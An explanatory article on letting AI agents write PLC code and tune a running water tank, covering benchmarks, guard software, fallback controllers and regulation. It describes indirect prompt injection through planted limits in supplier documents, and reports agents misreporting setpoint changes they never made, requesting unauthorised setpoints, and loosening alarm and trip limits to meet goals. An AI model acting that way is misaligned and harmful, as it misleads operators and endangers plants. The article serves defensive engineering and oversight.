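Pressing a lamp-test button shows only that the lamp works. A full test uses real water and continues until the operator responds. The water level passes 80% during the real-water test of the trip, so technicians can test the alarm during the same fill and confirm the level with a dipstick.

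Testers should record the level at which the alarm sounds. If they record only that it worked, an alarm that sounds at 89% would pass. Someone in the control room should check that the right message appears with the right priority, and that the horn is audible from the operator's chair. Timing the operator's response shows whether ten minutes is enough, particularly at night with one person on shift.

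After the test, a second person should confirm that every lever, bypass and shelved alarm is back in its normal state. At Buncefield, staff tested the high-level switch periodically but left it in a way that disabled it.

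## Having an AI agent write control code

An engineer who wants to change one of the tank's alarms or trips can now ask an AI agent to write the code. The agent may finish in minutes, but a program that compiles and passes its tests can still overfill the tank. Someone at the plant has to decide what the agent may change and what evidence to require before its code goes into a PLC.

### What agents can do

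PLC makers now sell agents that work inside their own programming software. Siemens' *Eigen Engineering Agent* describes one that connects to TIA Portal, the software for programming Siemens PLCs. The agent writes and adapts ladder logic and structured text, generates tests, fixes compile errors and configures hardware. It can also change a property across many parts of a project at once, which saves tedious work but means one misunderstood request can do a lot of damage. Siemens says that more than 100 companies in 19 countries use the agent and that it works two to five times as fast as manual engineering.

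Rockwell plans to release a similar product, FactoryTalk Conductor, in early 2027. It will connect agents to the company's programming software, an emulated controller and a simulation of the machine, according to Rockwell Automation (2026). iProUP's *Cómo la IA empieza a programar máquinas en fábricas* reports that speakers at Rockwell's 2026 trade fair agreed that engineers must assess each proposed change before authorising it.

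Some AI agents can download code to a real controller. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) demonstrates one on a Mitsubishi PLC that runs a small disc-sorting machine. The agent has four levels of access: it can give advice, write code, compile it and download it. An engineer has to start each compilation and confirm each download. In the demonstration, the engineer asked for a new sequence of coloured discs, and the machine ran it after he confirmed the download.

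Kersting and Benndorf also had to explain the machine's layout to the agent, because the list of signals did not show where the discs were stored or which way the belt moved. The tank has the same problem. Its float switch connects directly to the contactor and does not appear in the project file, so an agent that reads only that file cannot find out that the pump will lose power at 95%.

Agents can rebuild a program from records of a controller's inputs and outputs, which would help owners of old PLCs whose source code has been lost. In *Trace2ST* (Chang and Khan, 2026), Claude agents did this for 47 programs. The rebuilt program reproduced the recording exactly in 43 cases, and on unseen random inputs the rebuilt programs matched the originals on 94% of scans. Most of the remaining errors were in branches that the recording had never exercised. One pulse generator that had seemed perfect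 matched on only 13% of scans when the inputs were chosen to trigger rare behaviour.

A trip is a branch of this kind. A year of normal fills never takes the tank above 70%, so the records would contain no evidence of a trip at 90%. Chang and Khan repaired most of their programs by giving the agents one recording of rare behaviour, which raised average agreement from 80% to 98% on the 31 programs that needed it. An owner who rebuilds a program this way should take the trips from the hazard review and test each one.

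### How often the code works

Chen and colleagues gave eight models 301 programming tasks and compared each program's outputs with those of a correct program after every scan. Across four ways of using the models, 84% of the programs compiled but only 72% behaved correctly. GPT-5.5 did best when just asked for the code, with 84% correct. Longer programs were much harder, and the models averaged 49% correct on tasks where the correct program had more than 80 lines.

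How often a test checks the outputs also matters. Of 157 programs that ran to the end but misbehaved, 98 would have passed a test that checked only the final scan, because their outputs were correct in that scan.

Even a program that sends the right commands in the right order can fail on a real machine. In an example from *PLCWorld* (October 2026), a program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and then lifts it. If the gripper closes too slowly, it rises without the workpiece. PLCWorld therefore connects each program to a simulated plant, which responds to the program's outputs and sends back sensor readings.

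Its 100 tasks form two suites, one about moving equipment and one about handling workpieces. Easy tasks involve one basic function, medium tasks several functions of one job, and hard tasks separate jobs that share equipment or space. The team ran each program under several conditions, such as with slower devices, for a total of 473 cases. Reference programs completed all 473 without a safety violation, so every task could be completed safely. Conflicting outputs, prohibited movements and operating without an interlock all counted as violations.

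GPT-5.5 wrote three programs for each task, each in a single attempt without tools or feedback.

| Difficulty | Moving equipment: success | Moving equipment: safety violations | Handling workpieces: success | Handling workpieces: safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73% | 2% | 98% | 0% |
| Medium | 76% | 7% | 93% | 2% |
| Hard | 16% | 65% | 28% | 32% |

Across all suites, GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 84% of both easy and medium cases and in 24.5% of hard ones. The illustrative tank, with one pump and one sensor, resembles an easy task, while a plant where several machines share a crane or a pipe is closer to a hard one. Doubling the time allowed raised GPT-5.5's overall success rate by only 1.3 percentage points, so slowness explains few of the failures. GPT-5.5 also broke a safety rule along the way in 16 of its 889 successful cases.

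Before the simulation, each program had to pass a check of its format and its declared inputs and outputs. In 37% of the cases where GPT-5.5's program passed, it then failed the task or violated a safety rule in the simulation. That check was undemanding, so it is more worrying that none of four workflows that added compilation, repair or formal verification to GPT-5.5 consistently improved its results. They succeeded in 53% to 63% of cases, compared with 61% for GPT-5.5 alone in a matched run.

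PLCWorld's results do not cover the stronger models that AI companies have released since. The figures will probably become outdated quickly, because GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded in 2% of all cases and GPT-5.5 in 63%. The team also has not compared the simulation with measurements from physical equipment. A plant owner would learn more from trying the current model on a simulation of their own plant.

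### Systems that check their own work

Researchers at the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA designed SemaPLC, one of the four workflows in PLCWorld, to add code to existing projects. The agent reads the project's variables and reusable blocks, writes the code, reviews it against the requirement, compiles it and runs it with test inputs (Tu, Wang and colleagues, *SemaPLC*, 2026). Software outside the agent decides whether the job is finished. It compares the agent's claims with the log, invalidates all earlier results after any edit, and uses a hash to confirm that the delivered file is the one that last compiled.

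In one refinery task, a controller needed a setpoint of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter had failed. The agent's first version compiled but used 2,500 for both. The runtime test exposed the error, the agent corrected it, and the system compiled and tested the code again.

Across seven models, SemaPLC passed an average of 72.6% of 117 small tasks, while the best of three other systems passed 63.9%. On 65 tasks set in larger projects, it scored 52.2 out of 100 for matching a reference program's outputs, and the best alternative scored 31.4. These are clear improvements, but the scoring is too lenient for code that controls a safety trip. A program could fail 20% of the formal checks on a small task and still pass, and the score for larger projects excluded alarm and fault outputs.

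Other teams got worse results from SemaPLC. In PLCWorld, programs that had passed SemaPLC's own checks completed 242 of 414 simulated cases and broke a safety rule in 81. Chen and colleagues ran SemaPLC with GPT-4o and got 46% of programs right, compared with 73% when they asked GPT-4o directly for the code. Both teams had to adapt SemaPLC to their own tasks and budgets, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Development time reportedly fell by 45% on average in KUKA's internal projects, so engineers may find SemaPLC useful even where its checks are unreliable.

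*Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the automation company ABB that turns a written description of a plant into function block diagrams. The system splits the description into sections, extracts the text, finds the relevant library blocks and control strategies, and has GPT-5 write the logic in a simple notation. Ordinary code then converts that notation into a diagram. An engineer corrects and tests the diagram in the programming software, then loads it onto a controller.

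On 65 sections from ten plant descriptions, Spec2Control chose the right control strategy every time and made 98.6% of the main connections correctly. It also got 168 of 173 alarm settings right. The other five were missing or made up by GPT-5. At that rate, a plant with 1,000 alarm settings would have about 29 missing or made-up ones.

The comparison left out much of the logic that joins the blocks together, because that logic can be written correctly in many ways. Interlocks consist largely of this logic. Koziolek and colleagues found that GPT-5 generally expressed interlocks correctly but sometimes omitted safety features that were hard to build with the block library.

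They estimate that the system saves 94 to 96% of the labour. That figure excludes the time an engineer needs to check that the logic is right, which they put at a median of 42.8 minutes a section. Including it gives a smaller saving:

By hand: 86 to 128 minutes to build + 43 to check = 129 to 171 minutes

With Spec2Control: 5 minutes to correct + 43 to check = 48 minutes

The saving is then 63 to 72%, which is still large, but nearly all the remaining work is checking. A manager who expects a 95% saving may leave too little time to check the code.

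### When the code and its checks share a mistake

Siemens says that its agent validates and corrects its own work, so engineers review its output instead of building from scratch. This self-checking finds many slips but is much less likely to find a misunderstanding, because the agent may repeat the misunderstanding when it checks.

The PLCWorld program mentioned earlier, which passed checks based on the same mistake it made, came from the Agents4PLC workflow. The task was to release a workpiece from a gripper onto a receiver, where a signal confirmed that the workpiece had arrived. The program took the signal to mean that the receiver was ready, and waited for it before opening the gripper. The signal could come only after the gripper had opened, so the workpiece never moved.

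Suppose the tank's level sensor reports the empty space above the water instead of the water level. An agent that missed this might write a trip for readings of 90% or more and test it with a reading of 90%, and the test would pass. In the real tank, a reading of 90% would mean the tank was nearly empty, and the pump would run until the water overflowed or the float switch stopped it.

Agents4PLC uses model checking, the kind of search for broken rules that TSV performs. In PLCWorld, the model checking ran out of time on 69 of the 100 tasks, with a two-minute limit per attempt. The programs for 11 tasks satisfied all their rules and succeeded in 37 of 40 cases, with all three failures coming from the gripper program. The rules could also wrongly reject working programs. Programs for another 14 tasks broke their generated rules but succeeded in 49 of 53 cases without a safety violation.

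Model checking therefore gives good evidence when it finishes and somebody has stated the right rules. Timers can stop it from reaching a conclusion. When Tu and colleagues used model checking to judge a separate set of SemaPLC's programs, it reached no conclusion on any of the 174 rules for the 32 programs that contained a common type of timer. Many trips have a delay, so an owner should find out whether a checking tool can handle timers before relying on it.

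Writing the tests first helps somewhat. Chen and colleagues had each model write tests in one session and five programs in another, without showing it the tests. They repaired compile errors and used the tests to choose the best program, which raised the success rate from 75% to 83%. They point out that the tests and the program can still share a misunderstanding, because the same model interprets the requirement for both. Using a second company's model for the tests might reduce the risk, but an ambiguous requirement could mislead both models.

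It is better to have an engineer who has seen the tank write the tests and another engineer review them. People also make mistakes when writing tests. When PLC engineers audited the 117 small tasks before Tu and colleagues used them, they found defects in the checks for 43 of them.

### Hostile instructions in project documents

An agent can also write bad code because somebody has told it to. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads while doing legitimate work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that this is hard to prevent because instructions and data share the same model context.

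Instructions to an AI agent can be hidden in many places in a control project, such as comments in reusable blocks, device descriptions and suppliers' manuals. Siemens' agent reads electrical design files, which often come from another company. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with 41 scenarios, developed with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Fifteen involved coding agents, with the instructions hidden in places such as comments and configuration files. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) studies how instructions hidden in README files, the introductory documents of software projects, lead agents to leak private data. Both papers concern general software, but an agent could leak data from a control project in the same way.

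The hidden text can look harmless. For example, a note in a pump supplier's drawing might give the tank's trip limit as 97%. A filter could not recognise this as an attack, because 97% might be the correct limit in another plant.

Limits on what the agent can do are more dependable than attempts to make it recognise every trick. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends restricting its sources, allowing only the tools each task needs, and recording what it reads and requests. It also recommends repeating injection tests when the system changes, and warns against relying on the model's training or prompts alone. For the tank, the limits could be:

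| Action | May the agent do it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the project and approved documents | Yes, as copies | It needs them, but staff should know which documents it has read |
| Edit ordinary control logic | Yes, in the copy | A reviewer can compare the result with the baseline |
| Edit trips, alarms or input/output configuration | No, only propose a change | One wrong value could disable a protection |
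| Edit requirements, tests or the baseline | No | It could make the check fit the code |
| Compile and simulate | Yes, on a computer with no route to the plant | Mistakes there cannot move equipment |
| Download, change the PLC's mode or force values | No | These actions affect the real pump |

The row on configuration needs attention because agents are gaining access to more than program text. Siemens has extended its text-based source documents to cover hardware configuration, in a form AI systems can process, according to Automation World's *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production*.

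The computer that runs the agent should also have no general internet access, so a hidden instruction cannot make the agent send the project file elsewhere. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the project still leaves the plant. For its internal work, the SemaPLC team runs DeepSeek models on its own equipment, which avoids this but means buying and maintaining the hardware.

### Two edits to the tank's trip

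An agent can cause trouble without any hostile instruction. Suppose that, in this version of the plant, the agent is allowed to edit the trip, and the utility asks it to stop the nuisance trips that waves cause during manual fills. The agent raises the limit from 90% to 97%, and the nuisance trips stop. A month later, electrical noise in the level signal sets off the trip again. When asked to fix that, the agent adds a delay, so the pump stops only after the reading has stayed above the limit for four minutes.

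The next table shows where the pump would stop if an operator left it in manual with the outlet closed.

| Version of the trip | Float switch stuck | Float switch stuck and sensor reading 2 points low | Float switch working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 90%, no delay | 90% | 92% | 90% |
| First edit only: 97%, no delay | 97% | 99% | 95% |
| Second edit only: 90%, 4-minute delay | 94% | 96% | 94% |
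| Both edits: 97%, 4-minute delay | 101%, so 1 cubic metre overflows | 103%, so 3 cubic metres overflow | 95% |

With either edit alone, the pump still stops before the tank overflows, but with both, only the float switch prevents a flood. A reviewer could easily miss this. The second request shows a new four-minute delay, and a reviewer who still assumes the 90% figure from the written procedure would think the pump stops at 94%.

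Neither edit would show in a normal fill. The independent computer that checks the trip limit and delay would detect both edits. But if staff approved each edit and updated the computer's settings to match, it would then treat the dangerous combination as correct.

### Approving an agent's code

An agent's code should go through the plant's ordinary change approval, with some extra steps because the agent can produce edits faster than people can examine them. For the tank, the procedure could be:

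1. Before the agent starts, an engineer writes the requirements and tests from the hazard review and the wiring drawings. One test puts the pump in manual with the outlet closed and the float switch disabled. The pump has to stop before the water reaches 95%, even if the sensor reads 2 points low. The agent sees the requirements but not the tests.
2. The agent edits a copy of the project in which the trips and alarms are locked. A separate tool then compares the locked blocks with the baseline and rejects the file if any of them differ. If the request concerns a trip, as it did here, the agent proposes the change and an engineer makes it.
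3. The engineers compile the program and run a model checker on it. They count a timeout or an inconclusive result as a check still to be done, never as a pass.
4. They run the program with a simulated tank and compare the outputs after every scan. The tests include faults, such as a frozen level reading, a power cut during a fill and a pump left in manual.
5. Someone who did not write the request or the code reviews every difference from the baseline. The reviewer also works out the combined effect of this edit and earlier ones.
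6. The reviewer records a hash of the exact file, including limits, timers and input/output configuration. Any later edit, even to a comment, sends the file back to the third step.
7. Another person downloads the file, using a workstation and a credential that the agent cannot use. The workstation first checks the hash. Afterwards, the engineers use the separate reading device to confirm that the PLC holds the approved program and settings.
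8. Technicians test the trip with real water.

The first test would have stopped both edits. The 97% limit fails it immediately, and the four-minute delay fails even with the original limit, because a sensor that reads low lets the water reach 96%. The test works because it checks the actual water level in the tank. A test that only checked that the pump stopped four minutes after the reading reached 97% would have passed the dangerous version.

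The locks in the second step may also need checking, since a change elsewhere can affect a protection. According to the manual for PLCnext safety controllers, engineers should compare a safety checksum before and after replacing a device, because a different checksum means the input/output mapping has changed. The same comparison before and after an agent's edit would reveal a change that someone reviewing only the trip logic might miss.

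All this is a lot of work for a small edit. A plant can reduce it by approving several edits together once a month, which also makes it easier to see how they combine. It should still run the final test. SemaPLC, for example, tests a copy with extra test code, so the delivered program differs slightly from the tested one. On the tank, a test with real water would have exposed the combined effect of the agent's edits, because the float switch would have stopped the pump before the trip did.

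## Having an AI agent tune a running process

Engineers can test a new program before it controls a pump, but an agent that tunes a running process makes changes while the pump is operating. It may make dozens of changes a day, so nobody can review each one as thoroughly as a plant should review AI-written code. The owner has to decide beforehand what the agent may change and what takes over if it makes a mistake.

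In the examples here, the tank has a variable-speed pump that can add up to 1 cubic metre a minute. The PLC now runs a controller that adjusts the pump's speed to keep the level near a target, normally 70%, instead of filling from 40% to 70% and stopping. The controller's gains are the numbers that set how strongly it reacts when the level is off target. The alarm, the trip and the float switch are unchanged.

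### Four levels of authority

The control-system maker Yokogawa (2022) distinguishes AI that suggests targets to operators, AI that enters targets itself, and AI that controls equipment directly. Adjusting a controller's gains deserves its own level, because it changes how the controller behaves as well as its target.

| Level | What the agent may change on the tank | How fast | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
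| Advice | Nothing; it suggests a target | As often as operators find useful | The operator, who enters each change |
| Setpoints | The target level, between 60% and 75% | At most 2 points every 30 minutes | Engineers approve the limits, and software checks each change |
| Gains | Which of several tested sets of gains the controller uses | At most once a day, while the level is steady | An engineer, for each change |
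| Direct control | The pump's speed | Every few seconds | The plant's full change process, before the agent starts; an operator can switch it off |

Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* describes models that advise operators. The models, used at the German chemical company Evonik, recommend operating conditions for a distillation column, and operators review the recommendations before adjusting anything. Daily steam use fell by an average of 6% after the company began displaying the recommendations in late 2024. Evonik is now working on sending the results to the control system automatically, which would move the models up a level.

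Operators who accept good suggestions for months may stop checking them, so the PLC should enforce the 60% to 75% range even on targets that people enter.

Gains need more caution than targets because a mistake in a gain can stay hidden. A target of 74% appears on the display at once, but a bad gain may make no visible difference until customers suddenly stop drawing water, possibly weeks later. The table therefore limits the agent to sets of gains that engineers have already tested.

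### A guard between the agent and the controller

A guard is ordinary software that checks every command from the agent and refuses any that breaks a fixed limit. The tank's guard could run inside the PLC:

```
when the agent sends a request:
    if it names anything except the target level:      refuse
    if the new target is outside 60% to 75%:           refuse
    if it differs from the old one by over 2 points:   refuse
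    if the last change was under 30 minutes ago:       refuse
    if an operator set the target in the past hour:    refuse
    otherwise: write it, read it back
    record the request and the result

every scan:
    if no valid message from the agent for 10 minutes:
        target = 70%, agent = off, tell the operator
```

With these limits, the agent would need three changes over an hour to move the target from 70% to 75%. The timeout at the end covers an agent that has crashed or lost its connection, since its last target may no longer suit the conditions.

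Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, used a similar guard on a real air-handling plant in South Korea. The guard also limited the total change in an hour and over a whole run, which stops an agent from making a large change in many small steps.

The limits must be stored where the agent cannot edit them. If they were only in its written instructions, the agent could misread them, or hidden text in a document could override them. On the tank, engineers would put the guard in a locked block and let outside software write only one value, the requested target. The tuning agent should have no access to the engineering software, because it could use it to download a program without the guard.

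### Why limiting the target does not limit the level

Suppose the agent asks for a level of 75%, in permitted steps, while the controller has poor gains. Many controllers add up past errors to remove a small, lasting gap between the level and the target. If the gains give that sum too much weight, the total built up during a long fill keeps the pump running after the level has passed the target. With an overshoot of 12 percentage points, the level reaches 87%.

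The guard would have approved every request, yet the water level is 7 points above the alarm and 3 points below the trip. With gains this bad, the target would have to stay below 68% to avoid the alarm. With good gains, the level overshoots by 3 points, so it peaks at 78% for a target of 75%. The permitted range is therefore valid only for gains that engineers have tested, and anyone who changes the gains has to recheck it.

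A more elaborate guard can predict the result of each request. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested one on a simulated distillation column. Every five minutes, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed new purity targets. The guard copied the column's current state into a second simulation, ran it 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets, and blocked the targets if the result broke any of nine limits. On the tank, such a guard could predict the 87% peak and refuse the request if its simulation used the real gains.

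Rosenthal's guard did not stop slow drift at first. In one set of conditions, the unguarded model stopped aiming for the required purity in 6 of 10 runs. It treated the column's disturbed state as normal and kept moving its targets to match. The guard allowed the early steps because none of them would have broken a limit within 30 minutes. When it blocked a later step, it went back to the last target it had accepted, which had already drifted. The guard still cut the worst errors by more than 90%, but the column did not recover within the hour. Adding one clarifying instruction to the model's prompt stopped the drift in all ten repeat runs. The tank's guard avoids part of this problem by returning to 70%, a value engineers approved, when the agent fails.

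Rosenthal also found that 534 of the guard's 590 blocks occurred because the normal purity target was exactly on a safety limit, so even a tiny overshoot counted as a violation. In one set of conditions, the guard rejected the first proposal in all 50 runs, so none could start. Targets need to be inside the limits by at least the normal overshoot. The tank's highest target, 75%, is 5 points below the alarm.

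### Handing over to a simpler controller

A guard that checks only commands cannot help if an approved command turns out badly. The Simplex design adds protection based on the state of the process. Engineers originally developed it to test new controllers safely on critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It combines a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple controller that engineers do trust, and a monitor that selects which one controls the process. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller before the process leaves the region from which that controller can recover. Engineers have to work out the switching rule separately for each system.

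For the tank, the fallback could be the original fill program. Suppose it needs three minutes to stop a rise of 1 point a minute, because it slows the pump gently to avoid a pressure surge in the pipe. To be cautious, the owner assumes that the level rises at the full rate until the pump stops:

Latest takeover level = 90% − 3 minutes × 1 point a minute = 87%

If the monitor waited until 88% to take over, the level could reach 91% and trigger the trip. At exactly 87%, the water could still just touch the trip limit, so the owner needs some margin. If the monitor has its own sensor, that sensor could read 4 points lower than the PLC's, which reduces the takeover level to 83%. Setting it at 82% leaves one more point of margin. With accurate sensors, the fallback would then stop the 12-point overshoot at about 85%.

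The monitor should decide when to take over by assuming the fastest rise the pump can produce, not the current rate. At a current rate of half a point a minute, the fallback would need only 1.5 points, so a monitor using that rate could wait until 88.5%. But the agent or a badly tuned controller could speed up the pump just before the takeover, and the level would then reach 91.5%.

The monitor also needs a lower limit, because a pump that runs too slowly could leave customers without water. It makes sense to switch to the old program at 40%, since that program would start the pump at that level anyway. After any takeover, the agent should stay off until somebody has found the cause. Otherwise control could pass back and forth all night, with the level rising each time the agent returned.

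In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), a language model proposes an action, software tests it in a simulation, and the model tries again if it fails. After a fixed number of attempts, a conservative fallback or a human operator takes over. For the tank, a time limit would be better than a limit on attempts, because the water may rise a point for every minute the model spends on a new attempt.

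The fallback does not replace the trip or the float switch, because it runs in the PLC and anyone who altered the PLC's program could disable it along with the guard.

### Why alarm and trip limits must stay fixed

An agent that can change alarm and trip limits can improve its results by making the plant less safe. If its task is to reduce alarms, raising the alarm limit from 80% to 89% works immediately but leaves the operator little time to respond. If its task is to prevent shutdowns, raising the trip limit has a similar effect, as when the coding agent moved it to 97%.

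Operating data would not show the added risk of flooding. Six months of normal running would probably produce fewer nuisance trips and no floods, so the agent would rate the higher limit as better. As with a program rebuilt from records, these limits have to come from the hazard review.

The fallback calculation also depends on the limits. The latest takeover is at 87% because the trip is at 90%. If the agent lowered the trip to 85%, a takeover at 82% would leave no margin. If it raised the trip, a fault in the agent could both cause an overfill and delay the protection against it.

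The same ban should cover any setting that indirectly changes a limit, such as alarm delays, sensor scaling and the takeover level. An agent may still point out that an alarm sounds too often, and engineers can handle its suggestion like any other change request.

### Trials on working plants

The longest reported trial of direct control by a learned system is at a Japanese synthetic-rubber plant, formerly owned by JSR and now part of ENEOS Materials. Operators there had been adjusting two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes to keep its level steady and recover waste heat, which conventional control had not done well. ENEOS and Yokogawa used a simulator of the plant to train a model by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of repeated trials. For six months the model only recommended settings, and operators entered the ones they accepted, according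 to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

The model then controlled the valves directly for 35 days in early 2022, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the model stayed stable for almost a year while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and used 40% less steam than manual control. By 2026 it had been running for more than four years. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, said the model was "never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limited its actions, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off.

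Four years is a good record, but all the evidence for it comes from the two companies, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. The 40% saving is relative to people adjusting valves by hand, so a plant that already has good automatic control would probably save less. The trial tested a model trained for one column, so it provides little evidence about general-purpose language models.

Yokogawa has since installed several learned controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they directly control acid gas removal. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports initial results of 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity. The detailed evaluation was still under way.

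Joo and Kim tested language models on their air-handling plant, which supplies very dry air to a test chamber. In each of 14 live runs, an agent had to raise either the chamber's temperature or the dew point of the air leaving it to within a required range. The guard allowed the agent to change one setpoint, such as the supply-air temperature, which it could set between 15°C and 21°C. The team restored the original value afterwards. The agents succeeded in 12 runs. Dew-point runs took 15 to 21 minutes, and successful temperature runs took about an hour.

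The guard refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen named a setpoint the agent was not allowed to change, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one exceeded the limit on a single step. The number of refusals is partly due to the test design, because Joo and Kim did not tell the agents which setpoint they could change. In 11 cases the agent tried to adjust the chilled water, which the plant's documents recommend adjusting together with the supply air, so an agent can have a sensible reason for a change that nobody has authorised.

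The agents controlled the process more reliably than they reported on it. In at least four runs, they reported setpoint changes they had not made. One agent reported five changes over 3 hours and 10 minutes without sending any commands, and gave readings that supposedly confirmed four of them. When it noticed that the setpoint had not moved, it blamed the plant. Operators should therefore rely on the guard's log, and the tank's display should show the target stored in the PLC instead of the one the agent reports.

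Rosenthal's simulations suggest that a language model is better suited to bringing a process to its target than to holding it there. When the column had to reach its target from unusual starting conditions, adding the model to a good conventional controller cut the largest errors by a factor of 2.8. When the column was already on target and the feed changed, adding the model made them about ten times larger. A second model also did worse than the conventional controller at this, but by a factor of about two. With a simpler controller like the tank's, adding the unguarded model made errors roughly 2 to 8 times larger in all four disturbances tested. For the tank, these results favour an agent that occasionally chooses a target and leaves the PLC to hold it.

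### The December 2025 guidance

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, published advice for owners who want to use AI with operational technology (OT), the equipment that controls physical processes. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can produce plausible but false information. The invented setpoint changes in South Korea are an example of such false information.

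Principle 4, on oversight and failsafes, begins, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." The agencies recommend involving operators in decisions, especially critical ones, and being cautious with AI that directly influences control, because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". Where AI is updating control logic, they suggest having a person step in at points such as safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state.

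The agencies also tell owners to "establish failsafe mechanisms that enable AI systems to fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". Plants should include AI failures in their safety and incident procedures, with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. The log should record the AI under its own identity, separate from any person or ordinary machine. The agencies also advise setting thresholds for returning to conventional control. They recommend sending data out to the AI without giving it lasting access to the plant's network, but an agent that writes setpoints must also send something back, and that return path should carry only requests to the guard.

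The agencies' voluntary guidance advises owners to limit active control by AI without a person involved, but does not ban it. NSA (2025) recommends human involvement in "critical decisions". On the tank, that would allow an agent to move the target by 2 points unattended, while a change to the trip would still need an engineer.

### The case for more autonomy

Requiring approval for every change can make reviews less careful, because few people stay equally attentive over dozens of decisions. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, the ENEOS operators would have had to make 96 decisions a day. Automatic control reduced their workload and let them watch the rest of the plant.

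Honeywell, another maker of control systems, also wants agents to handle abnormal situations. Experienced operators are retiring, and the company argues that agents can help newer staff run a plant as well as a veteran. In several pilots, Honeywell's system predicted incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes before the alarms, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition for Borouge International*. The chemical company Borouge tried it in live production in Abu Dhabi. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) reports potential gains of up to 20% in efficiency and a 20% cut in downtime, but these are projections from a trial.

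An earlier warning is valuable, and it doesn't require the agent to act. Automatic action is hardest to justify in abnormal situations, because they are rare, vary a lot and leave little time to correct a mistake. Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn* reports that when the Swedish research institute RISE tested AI agents on a simulated timber dryer whose moisture sensor slowly drifted, none of the agents identified the fault, no alarm sounded and the timber was damaged. This happened even though the agents could request actions only within preset limits.

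CISA and its partners also warn that people who rely on AI lose the skills they need when it fails. Operators who seldom run the tank by hand would have to do so if the agent stopped working. Regular practice helps, and switching the agent off for one shift a month would provide it while also testing the fallback.

An owner can reasonably give an agent more freedom if the plant recovers even when nobody notices the problem in time. The tank's agent could change targets overnight because the fallback, the trip and the float switch all act without an operator. If recovery depended on somebody reaching the pump within three minutes, the agent should only give advice.

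### European rules on AI safety components

The European Union regulates AI more strictly when it performs a safety function. From 20 January 2027, its Machinery Regulation will also require an outside body to assess six categories of equipment, according to a European Parliament summary. One category is safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A manufacturer whose model stops learning after installation should ask early whether that wording covers the model.

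The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, would also have applied its high-risk requirements directly to such machinery. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed most of that overlap. Instead, the Commission must add safeguards to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 that reflect the AI Act's requirements on, among other things, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until standards specific to machinery exist, manufacturers can use those adopted under the AI Act to show compliance, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

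In *AI omnibus* (2026), the industry group DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the end of double assessments, which it estimated would save a typical smaller manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe objected that AI increasingly replaces mechanical safeguards, so a failure could kill workers, and that strict requirements are necessary, not an administrative burden. Whether workers lose protection depends mainly on how closely the Commission's new rules match the old ones. Until the new rules apply, manufacturers will have fewer binding requirements written specifically for AI.

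The amended AI Act also clarifies that AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation, is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that adjusts the tank's target to save electricity would probably fall outside the definition if a failure could do no worse than wet the floor. If the tank held a toxic liquid, the same agent might fall within it. The new wording does not mention other safeguards, so fitting a float switch may not be enough to keep the agent outside the definition. Water utilities also have to check a separate list in the AI Act, which covers safety components used in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. The machinery amendment did not remove water supply from that list.
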